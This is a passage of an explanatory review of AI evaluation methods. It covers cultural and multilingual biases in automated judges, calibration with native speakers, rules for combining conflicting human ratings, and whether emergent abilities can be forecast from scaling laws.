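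### Images and the software that scores them

Evaluators often score generated images with software that measures how closely an image resembles a photograph or matches its prompt. In two studies, researchers compared these scores with the opinions of people from the countries the images depicted.

Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens*, had three models generate images of landmarks, clothing and food from ten countries. Three people from each country rated the images from 1 to 5 for their similarity to real photographs of the same thing, their match with the description and their realism.

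The image model FLUX's pictures of the United States and the United Kingdom matched their descriptions best. The lowest average scores in the three categories were 2.28 for architecture from Azerbaijan, 1.54 for clothing from Ethiopia and 1.55 for food from South Korea. The difference between countries well represented in training data and the rest was not statistically significant, and South Korea is in the well-represented group.

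The automatic scores barely tracked the raters' judgments of similarity. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order, three standard measures had correlations between 0.05 and 0.14 in strength. A measure that the researchers trained on the raters' judgments reached only 0.18. Averages from three raters per country are noisy, so no measure could have come close to 1, but these results are still poor. The standard measures compare visual features, not their meaning, so a different camera angle can lower an image's score more than the wrong pattern on a ceremonial dress.

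*Exposing Blindspots* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested image generation and editing for China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States. When a prompt named no country, the five models tended to produce modern, American-looking scenes. The researchers also told editing models five times in a row to make an image represent a given subject in a given country. People from that country rated the original and the versions after one, three and five edits.

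Over the five edits, CLIPScore, a common measure of how well an image matches a text, stayed level or rose slightly, while human ratings fell sharply in every country. The models often added superficial signs of a country, such as flags or a different colour palette, which may match the words of a prompt without making the scene more accurate. However, the human score averages ratings for cultural representation and image quality, so some of the fall may come from damage that repeated editing would do to any picture.

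Seo and colleagues also built a measure that uses cultural knowledge. It retrieves text from Wikipedia, generates yes-or-no questions from it, and has a model answer them about the image. Its choice of the best of the four versions matched the raters' choice 73.8% of the time, and its choice of the worst matched 83.7% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. These results are promising, but raters tended to prefer the unedited image, so a rule that always chose the original as best might have done well too.

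### Judges that are more generous in some languages

Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of a language model as a multilingual judge. *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* compared GPT-4 with more than 20,000 human judgments of texts in English and eight other languages. GPT-4 usually agreed with the raters, but this is weak evidence that it judges well, because it gave most texts the top score and most of the texts were good. In Portuguese and Chinese, raters disagreed with one another on 26% of the texts, and GPT-4 almost always gave those texts full marks.

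The researchers also shuffled a tenth of the words in some texts and had GPT-4 rate how natural the language was. In one of the three writing tasks, its scores for Chinese and Japanese didn't fall. Word order is fairly flexible in both languages, which may explain part of this, but a native speaker would probably notice the shuffling.

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (July 2026) separated the effect of language from that of content by giving eight judges the same requests and answers in 23 languages. People had checked the translations. Four of the judges were general models that scored answers from 1 to 5. The other four were reward models, which developers train to score answers and use to improve other models.

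Average scores from the general models differed by up to about half a point between languages. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. Languages with less text on the web generally received higher scores, although models tend to perform worse in them.

Developers can easily miss this bias because they usually test a judge by checking how often it picks the better of two answers. If a judge scores every answer half a point higher in Hindi than in English, it still picks the same answer from each pair. The eight judges picked the better answer more than 90% of the time in most languages.

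| Pair | English, better answer | English, worse answer | Hindi, better answer | Hindi, worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 2.7 |

The judge picks the better answer in every pair in both languages. If two answers deserve scores of q₁ and q₂ and the judge adds b to everything in a language, the difference between them is

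(q₁ + b) − (q₂ + b) = q₁ − q₂

The extra b cancels out, so a test based on pairs can't detect it. But a company that accepts every answer scoring at least 3 will accept three of the six English answers, all of them the better ones, and five of the six Hindi answers, including two of the worse ones.

Zhou and colleagues found gaps of this kind when they applied one cut-off to all languages. One reward model picked the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but it accepted 23% of answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian. For a request to explain why free speech leads to hate speech, an answer that accepted the premise scored −4.51 in English, below the cut-off, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it. A safety filter that used such a judge would let more harmful text through in some languages than in others.

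The shift would mislead an evaluator comparing a model's Hindi with its English, but it matters less when comparing two models in Hindi, because both get the same extra half point. Two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern, and their acceptance rates differed by 14 to 33 percentage points between languages. Both judges are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so the gap may be smaller in the best current judges.

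Uncertainty may be part of the cause. Scores tended to be higher in languages where a model gave the wording of the answers a lower probability. But language still affected the score after the researchers accounted for this. Within a single language, lower-probability answers to chat requests usually scored lower, which is the opposite of what we would expect if uncertainty raised scores.

Judges can also give different verdicts on the same answer depending on its language. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five models assess parallel versions of correct reference answers across 25 languages. Agreement between languages on yes-or-no verdicts, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from 0.07 to 0.54 across models and tasks.

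Some of the low kappa values exaggerate the inconsistency, because kappa falls when nearly all verdicts are the same. On one task, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and still had a kappa of 0.14. But Llama 3.3 accepted only about 60% of the reference summaries, with a kappa of 0.23, so its verdict often depended on the language. Neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved consistency. A majority vote of three models was more consistent than the best of the three on only two of the five tasks.

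### Mistakes that local readers notice

These experiments used the same content in every language, so they measured language bias rather than cultural bias. *JuICE* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether judges detect cultural mistakes. It contains 1,050 stories, creative suggestions and pieces of practical advice that three models wrote for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. The texts are in English and in each country's main language.

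Two native speakers and two models independently marked the errors in each text. Native speakers then checked every mark, and the researchers kept only those that both speakers for that text considered errors. This left 7,470 errors, some of which were wrong facts or bad grammar that a careful outsider could check. Recognising others required familiarity with the local culture. In a story set in Bangladesh, for example, a character goes to a coffee shop, but local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. An Indonesian story uses jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although many Indonesians associate it with funerals.

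The researchers had ten models find the errors and calculated an F1 score for each:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of marked errors that a judge finds, and precision is the share of the judge's own marks that match a marked error. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a recall of 55%, a precision of 46% and an F1 of 0.51. No judge found more than 48% of the errors that people had found themselves.

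The judges did worst at noticing when a text left out essential cultural context. The six best found only 19% to 31% of these omissions, compared with 36% to 72% of language mistakes. Giving one model, Gemma 4, definitions and examples of each kind of error raised its recall from 34% to 39% but lowered its precision from 60% to 52%.

Checking texts against written sources doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers checked claims against Wikipedia, F1 was only 0.20. They also compared texts with recorded cultural norms. A text saying that modern Korean bakeries sometimes put black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream passed this check because it fitted a recorded norm that Korean garlic bread is often sweet, but the Korean raters said that such desserts don't exist.

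The native speakers missed errors too. They marked an average of 2.26 per text, while the final dataset has about seven, so the two models probably flagged most of the errors and people only confirmed them. People may be quicker to accept an error that has already been flagged. Even so, *JuICE* is better evidence for using judges alongside native speakers than for leaving judges out. Some of the judges' apparent false alarms may also be real errors on which the two speakers disagreed.

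### Calibrating a judge with native speakers

Automated judges are cheap, and they can score thousands of Bengali texts overnight for an evaluator who would struggle to find ten qualified raters. They can also be very consistent. When Hada and colleagues repeated a request to GPT-4 five times at a temperature of zero, it gave the same score each time. But consistent scores can still be wrong, for example if a judge always scores half a point too high. Judges tend to overscore most, and to differ most from their own English judgments, in languages with little training text, where evaluators often have the fewest human raters to check them.

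Hada and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating a judge against human ratings in each language before using it. The evaluator can use the correction described earlier, but has to calculate it separately for each language from a sample that both people and the judge have scored. If the judge averages 4.1 in Hindi and native speakers average 3.5 on the same answers, the evaluator subtracts 0.6 from the judge's later Hindi scores.

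A sample of 100 answers per language can be enough. If the gap between the judge's score and the human score has a standard deviation of 0.8 points across answers, the standard error of the correction is 0.8/√100 = 0.08. The margin of error is then about 0.16 points, small enough to detect a shift of half a point. Covering 23 languages with three raters per answer takes 6,900 ratings, and the calibration must be repeated for each new judge. The sample must include plenty of bad answers, because a judge that gives everything full marks will look accurate on a sample of good ones.

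An evaluator can also estimate the correction without raters, by giving the judge matched answers in every language and removing the differences between the languages' average scores. Zhou and colleagues found that this reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 60.9% on average. Some of the gap remained because the spread of scores also differs between languages, and because some answers gain more from a change of language than others. The correction depends on knowing which language a text is in, which is hard when people mix languages. Matched answers make scores comparable across languages, but they don't show whether the judge is right in any of them. Native speakers can check that, although their own standards differ somewhat between countries.

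Neither correction helps with mistakes the judge doesn't detect. If it gives 4 points to a story with the coffee shop and 4 to one with the tea stall, subtracting half a point leaves both at 3.5. Native speakers have to read some texts without seeing the judge's marks to measure how many such mistakes it misses. For the remaining texts, the judge can flag possible errors for them to confirm or reject, which takes them less time than searching for every error themselves.

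## How should conflicting judgments be combined?

Suppose 100 people rate one answer from a chatbot, 80 of them from country A and 20 from country B. The answer is called harmful by 16 raters from country A (20%) and 14 from country B (70%). That is only 30 of the 100, so a majority vote labels the answer harmless, even though most raters from country B called it harmful. More careful raters would not change this, because the result comes from the rule for combining their ratings.

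### Five rules applied to one answer

| Rule | Result | Whose judgment counts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 30%, harmless | Everyone the evaluator happened to recruit, equally |
| Reweighting, with equal weight for A and B | 45%, harmless | Every member of a chosen population, equally |
| Separate results | Harmless in A, harmful in B | The majority within each group |
| Whole distribution | 30% harmful, 70% harmless | Left to whoever uses the result |
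| Jury with 8 of 12 seats for B | 53%, harmful | People chosen for this case |

A majority vote among annotators is only as fair as the way they were recruited. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, argues that majority voting typically preserves a Western, White and male view. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) suggests treating an answer as unsafe if the rules inferred for any demographic group mark it as unsafe. This protects country B, but it can only make a standard stricter. If ten groups each flagged 5% of harmless answers by chance, the combined rule would flag about 40% of them.

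Reweighting counts each country's ratings in proportion to its share of a target population. If A and B have equal shares, the figure is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 70% = 45%, and the verdict changes only if B's share exceeds 60%. The evaluator still has to choose the population, which could be a product's users, a country's citizens or the people an answer might hurt. With equal shares, the result is also less precise because half of it now depends on twenty raters, which raises its standard error from about 4 percentage points to nearly 6.

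In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) reweighted their results and also reported them by group. They work for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, and had 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain compare 28 models in pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first when the results were weighted to census data. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons over 55. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. An evaluator who split the results only by ethnicity would have missed the largest differences, which were between age groups. Even when results are reported separately, each group contains a minority who disagree with the rest, such as the 30% in country B who consider the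 answer harmless.

Keeping the whole distribution preserves every vote, but an overall figure of 30% objecting doesn't show whether raters in the two countries objected at the same rate. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) therefore argue that a decision-maker needs to know who disagrees and why.

Their software learns to predict how each individual rater in a dataset would score a new comment. An operator allots the seats on a jury by attributes such as gender, race and politics. The software fills each seat with a randomly chosen rater who matches, predicts the raters' scores, and repeats the draw many times to reach a stable verdict. In the example, giving country B seven of the twelve seats yields an expected 49% and giving it eight yields 53%, so one seat decides the outcome. The software can search for such tipping points.

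Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to compose juries for judging toxic comments. The share of non-White members in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times that in the training data, and the juries reversed an average of 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions.

An operator can also pick jurors to get a desired verdict, and Gordon and colleagues accept that racist jurors would produce a racist classifier. They reply that every classifier already has a jury that nobody chose deliberately, and that publishing the jury's composition lets other people challenge it. But publication only exposes a bias and doesn't remove it. The jurors' votes are also predictions of how real people would vote, and those people never see the comment.

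### When the choice is between two answers

Evaluators often need to know which of two answers is better, and a welfare function can turn several people's ratings into one number for each answer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, propose benchmarks that model each juror separately and then apply such a function. One family of functions is

w = ((j₁^(1−α) + … + jₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α))

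Here j₁ to jₙ are the jurors' ratings, and α sets how much the lowest ratings matter. When α is 0, w is the ordinary average. When α is 1, w is defined as the geometric mean, and as α grows without limit, w approaches the lowest rating. We can treat each country as one juror whose rating is the share of its people who find an answer acceptable, and compare the original answer with a more cautious one.

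| Answer | Country A | Country B | Average (α = 0) | Geometric mean (α = 1) | Lowest (α → ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 30% | 55% | 49% | 30% |
| Cautious | 60% | 45% | 52.5% | 52% | 45% |

The original answer has the higher average, but the cautious one scores higher on the other two measures. More data can't settle which α is right, because α expresses how much one group may lose for another to gain. The formula also assumes that different people mean the same thing by the same rating. If they don't, a few raters who use extreme scores can sway an average, and a rule that counts only the lowest score lets any group veto an answer.

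### Separating facts from values

Voting is a poor way to settle a question of fact. To find out whether a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine, an evaluator should check the dose, whatever the raters thought. Raters from one country may also notice a local insult that outsiders miss, and the evaluator can check for this by asking for their reasons. Only the disagreement that remains after these checks is about values.

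For questions of value, an evaluator can survey people's beliefs or have everyone apply one written standard. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tried both on 200 Twitter posts, with 20 raters in each of three groups. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.20 among raters who gave their personal view of whether a post was hateful, 0.15 among those given only a short definition, and 0.78 among those who applied detailed guidelines. The detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement from the ratings. Somebody still has to decide what such guidelines say, but people can dispute that choice because it is written down.

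Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that asking raters only about facts and letting a program apply the rule gives different verdicts from asking raters whether the rule was broken. They wrote rules for school meals, office clothing, dogs in apartments and online comments. Some participants said whether an item had features that the rule prohibited, such as high sugar content in a meal, without seeing the rule. Others saw the rule and judged whether the item broke it. The feature answers implied more violations in all four settings, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs. Evaluators who want to know whether people think an answer breaks a rule therefore have to show them the rule and ask whether the answer breaks it.

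### Whose standard should apply?

Some writers want a common minimum that no local majority can override, usually based on human rights. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) argues that countries could agree on such a minimum for different religious, ethical or political reasons, even though they could not agree on a full set of values. Röttger and colleagues cite some evidence for this from a survey in eight countries, where views on sexually explicit language differed strongly but people everywhere considered support for mass murder or human trafficking very harmful.

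Critics reply that human rights are Western ideas and that a practice can violate rights in one society and be lawful in another. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) answers that people around the world have claimed these rights for themselves, from indigenous movements to the Arab Spring. A harder problem is that the minimum covers little. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) notes that negative rights, which protect people from treatment such as torture, have wide support but limited scope. A minimum would settle the dispute between countries A and B if the answer encouraged violence, but probably not if it was a crude joke about a religion. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) would still put the minimum first, and accepts that this rules out many preferences people have.

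Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) defend local standards in *Societal and technological progress*. They doubt that people would agree on one ethics even with unlimited time and information, and they want communities to shape the rules of the systems they use. On this view, country B should get a model that meets its own standard. They also doubt that people can reliably separate facts from opinions, since standards of evidence vary between cultures too. But they do draw the distinction an evaluator needs, between disagreements that better information could resolve and those it could not.

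Local control could let a majority in country B impose rules that harm a minority there. Leibo and colleagues reply that their position does not mean "anything goes", because living together depends on fair procedures and on condemning extreme acts such as war crimes. They treat these limits as practical agreements rather than timeless truths. Even so, the limits reintroduce a minimum standard, and much of the practical dispute is then about how much it should cover and who sets it.

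Pluralists want one model to represent several views, and Sorensen and colleagues describe three things a test could look for. A model could present the whole range of reasonable answers to a contested question. It could follow country B's standards when a user asks it to. Or its answers could match a population's, so that if 30% of people consider the original answer harmful, the model would also call it harmful 30% of the time. The researchers measured this kind of match in models that are now old, using survey questions and a scale where 0 means identical distributions. For one model, Gemma 7B, the distance from Americans' answers was 0.36 before training to follow human preferences and 0.52 afterwards. The distance also grew for nearly all the other models they tested.

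Presenting several views can give a weak position the same standing as a strong one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, and they exclude questions with a verifiable answer. Somebody must still decide which views are reasonable. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), which tests whether people on both sides of an issue approve of an answer, concedes that answers can include only significant positions, since covering every one would make them far too long. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) objects that several answers can share one questionable assumption. For example, a model's output might cover many perspectives on a street plan, all of which assume that a photograph shows how accessible the street is. The paper recommends that developers keep a record of dissent and explain how they combined judgments.

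In *Computational Hermeneutics* (hermeneutics is the theory and practice of interpretation), Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) question whether one standard test can judge cultural work. They argue that a poem or a conversation has meaning only in context and can support several valid readings. They want evaluations to run over several exchanges, include people, and measure the cultural setting as well as the output. Raters of the disputed answer would see the whole conversation, learn who asked and why, and judge how the exchange developed.

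Such evaluations are slow and hard to compare, and a company still has to choose between two models. Kommers and colleagues accept standard tests for well-defined tasks with a single correct solution, and they point to benchmarks that already use longer conversations and human raters. Their proposal gives an evaluator better evidence about why country B objects, but no rule for what to do if the objection remains.

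### How OpenAI handled disagreement

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked four responses to each of up to 20 value-laden requests. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying its Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and most differences were in areas such as political and sexual content. OpenAI adopted some changes that reflected preferences shared across the group, and left disagreements among participants for later research.

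*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) provides criteria that the participants wrote or rated for 986 of the requests. One version keeps all the usable criteria, including conflicting ones. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria with the highest average ratings, so it favours dominant views. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes one criterion that the model should give relevant Islamic context and another that it should avoid religious commentary unless the user wants it, while the short version omits both.

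The full version's scoring also involves a choice about whose judgment counts. Each criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion rated by 16 people therefore counts twice as much as one given the same rating by a single person. Multiplying by the number of raters instead would make it count 16 times as much.

In a follow-up study, both versions matched the group's combined ranking on about three quarters of pairs of responses, but they predicted an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time. The short version may still lose information despite the similar results, because the combined ranking also dilutes minority views. Hitzig and colleagues write that no single way of combining preferences is correct, and recommend reporting contested cases by subgroup or under several weightings.

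### What it costs to cover many groups

Results by subgroup are expensive because each group needs enough raters. With 100 raters, a figure of 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Estimating it equally well in each of ten groups takes 1,000 raters. Suppose a benchmark has 500 answers, each rating takes a minute, and raters earn £9 an hour, the rate that Petrova and colleagues paid. Wages are then £7,500 for one pooled group and £75,000 for ten. Measuring the gap between two groups with the same precision takes about 200 raters in each, because both figures contain error. Dividing ten countries by two genders and three age bands makes 60 groups, each needing enough raters.

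Few datasets come close to this. Röttger and colleagues mention one in which 641 raters judged only 15 posts. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reanalysed part of the Prolific data and lists 14,266 votes for the largest ethnic group and 1,392 for the smallest. Other things being equal, the smaller group's results have about three times the sampling error.

Petrova and colleagues use a statistical model that starts from each AI model's overall score and adjusts it for raters' age, ethnicity and politics as far as the data support. This makes small samples more useful, but it also pulls their results towards the average, which can hide a real difference in a group with few raters.

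An evaluator can also save money by recruiting large groups only for contested answers. In the 500-answer example, ten raters from each of ten groups could first judge every answer for £7,500. If 100 answers were contested, 1,000 new raters could judge those for another £15,000, making the total £22,500 instead of £75,000. Ten raters per group would usually reveal a gap as wide as the one between countries A and B, but they would often miss a gap between 20% and 35%.

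## Can abilities that appear as models grow be predicted?

Developers can often use small models to forecast how well a larger one will predict text. It is much harder to forecast whether the larger model will succeed at a particular task, especially when every existing model fails at it. Later stages of training have further unexpected effects, including bad behaviour that nobody meant to teach.

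### The error that falls smoothly

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns by predicting the next token in a huge collection of text. Researchers measure its error by the loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.7 corresponds to a typical probability of about 7% for the right token, and a loss of 2.2 to about 11%.

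A scaling law describes how the loss falls as developers train larger models on more text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which in simpler letters is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that remains however large N and D become. Researchers estimate E, A, B, a and b from models they have already trained.

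Suppose E is 1.7, both exponents are 0.3, and a small model's other two terms are 0.4 and 0.6, for a loss of 2.7. Because 10^0.3 is about 2, multiplying the parameters and the text by ten halves those two terms and lowers the loss to 2.2. Another tenfold increase in both lowers it to 1.95. Each step takes about 100 times as much computing as the last, since computing is roughly proportional to N × D, and reduces the loss by less, but the gains remain predictable.

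Estimating the law takes care. The two most influential studies, from 2020 and 2022, reached different conclusions about whether parameters should grow faster than data, and developers who followed the first trained their models on too little text. *Small-Scale Experiments* attributes many such problems to poor choices of training settings, such as the learning rate. Its researchers fitted a law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, no clear law appeared. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Even then, small errors in the fit grow as researchers extrapolate further.

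### Sudden jumps in task scores

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, while a task may depend on a few tokens. A model can therefore improve at predicting common phrases without improving at multiplication.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of emergent abilities, for which scores stayed near guessing level over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. On a test of short sums and multiplications, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion, so the threshold depends on the model family as well as the task. On MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, but some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

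A model's failure at a task can be a misleading guide to what larger models will do. In the Word in Context test, a model must say whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its design or training method might be the reason. Google's PaLM later succeeded with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design. Extrapolating from GPT-3 would not have predicted this, and researchers who accepted the proposed explanation might have abandoned a design that worked.

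### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Over 92% of the claimed cases on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, used one of two all-or-nothing scores. One gives credit only if the answer matches the reference exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first.

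If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all n tokens of an answer right with probability pⁿ. The table shows this probability for ten tokens.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of correct tokens | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

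Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 70% barely changes the exact-match score, but raising it from 80% to 95% adds 49 percentage points. A small test makes the change look even more abrupt. At 50% per-token accuracy, a model would score zero on a 100-question test about 91% of the time, even though its true success rate is above zero.

When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many token changes each answer needed to be correct, performance improved smoothly with model size. Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, reports that 25 of 29 metrics showed no emergence. Wei and colleagues had themselves raised the possibility that exact-match scoring "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". They doubted that this was the whole explanation because they also saw jumps on multiple-choice tasks.

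All-or-nothing scoring can turn steady improvement into a sudden rise, but the rise still matters to users. If one digit of a ten-digit account number is wrong, the money goes to the wrong place. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes this point about all-or-nothing scores in general, and notes that the US House Science Committee nonetheless described the original claim as "debunked".

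In principle, a developer could forecast the jump by extrapolating the accuracy per token and raising it to the tenth power. But this calculation magnifies small errors. If the forecast is 90% per token and the true figure is 93%, the predicted success rate is 35% and the actual one 48%. The model's mistakes also aren't independent, since a mistake in carrying a digit can make several other digits wrong. CSET also points out that researchers found the smoother scores only after they had seen the jumps.

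Scores that give partial credit can measure the wrong thing. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724, which is wrong by only one digit but off by 7,000. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) examined a word-unscrambling task. As models grew, the number of edits needed to correct their answers fell at first and then levelled off, while exact-match accuracy jumped. The two scores were only weakly related, so a good forecast of one would not give a useful forecast of the other.

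Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, criticise another smooth measure, the Brier score. For each question, it adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, so lower is better. Suppose a test has four options, each correct equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on the first option gets an average score of

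¼ × 0 + ¾ × 2 = 1.5

On four-option questions, a model that puts all its probability on a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, which is twice as good, although neither model knows anything about the questions. A model's Brier score can therefore improve because the model has become less overconfident, even if it hasn't learned the task.

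Du and colleagues still found jumps under continuous measures that they considered more suitable. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also reports jumps in the probability that a model gave to the correct answer on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Scoring rules therefore explain many jumps, especially in arithmetic and other exact-match tasks, but not all.

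### How many tasks improve predictably?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related task scores to loss. Scores improved along a smooth and predictable curve on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend.

The 39% figure depends on the models and tests chosen. Lourie and colleagues compare results on ten of the tasks with those from a second study and show three tasks whose curves differed. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in the other, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because that study's models were too similar in loss. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might likewise look regular over a wider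 range of models.

Comparisons between training datasets were also fragile. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, using a test that asked questions about a conversation. The collection that appeared better at a given loss depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or on computer code. A developer who relied on only one of these measurements could easily choose the wrong collection.

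An average score can stay flat while performance on different questions moves in opposite directions. Wu and Lo found this on six tasks when they grouped the questions by difficulty and compared 56 models. As models grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, fell and then rose steadily.

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
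| Smallest | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| Second | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| Third | 45% | 25% | 35% |
| Largest | 70% | 30% | 50% |

The average shows no change until the largest model, although both groups were changing in the smaller ones. Wu and Lo therefore forecast each group separately and combine the results. This works only if the pattern in each group is already visible in the smaller models. They advise against relying on any single method to forecast new abilities.

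### The same training can give different results

Most scaling curves use one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained models many times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training examples. Some seeds gave smooth curves across sizes, and others gave sudden jumps.

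In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that had not. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful models rose more gradually. There was also a real minimum size, since no model succeeded with fewer than three layers, the successive stages through which a model processes text.

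Suppose small, medium and large models have a 20%, 50% and 80% chance of learning a skill, and a developer trains one of each. The developer has a 64% chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success, equally likely at the medium or large size, and a 20% chance of seeing a model fail where the next smaller one succeeded. A developer who sees the clean jump might conclude that the skill needs a certain size, although the chance of learning it rises steadily.

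Zhao and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models by resetting the top part of existing Qwen models and training them further. When 10% of the training data came from MMLU, the scores of 80 copies of the half-billion-parameter model fell into two clusters, one near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All the copies of a model three times as large scored about 25% or higher. The clusters remained under a continuous score, so pass-or-fail scoring had not created them.

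This evidence is weaker than the arithmetic result. The copies that scored near zero had mostly failed to give an answer in the required format, so the split is weak evidence of differences in knowledge. Resetting part of a model is also not the same as training a new one from scratch. Nobody trains the largest models 80 times, so it isn't known how much luck affects them.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines ten training runs at each of five sizes of the Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared abruptly and at random times, when the model learned which earlier tokens to draw on for the task. Learning this attention pattern may help explain the jumps, but it gives little warning of them because the pattern and the ability appear together.

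### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Snell and colleagues found a way to get information from models that still fail. Fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes the ability appear at a higher loss, and so in a weaker model, than it would if the model saw only a few examples in its prompt. More examples move the threshold further. They describe performance as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

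Here L is the model's loss, B is the score from guessing, and E is the loss below which the score starts to rise. The researchers fine-tuned unfinished versions of a model with 3 billion parameters on different numbers of examples, estimated how E depends on that number, and extrapolated back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. They then checked the result against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

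The method located the threshold on all four tasks tested. It worked up to 4.3 times ahead in computing on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 2.3 times on a grammar test and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. This is a short way ahead, since four times the computing is enough to double both the parameters and the training text. On GSM8K, one forecast failed although the forecasts on either side of it succeeded.

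The researchers counted a forecast as correct if it came within 0.1 of the true loss, which is not a strict standard. In another example, they used Meta's LLaMA 2 models to forecast success on APPS, a hard programming test on which even the 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16% of the problems. The predicted threshold was a loss only 0.15 lower, but reaching it would take a model with about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). They had no model that large to test the forecast.

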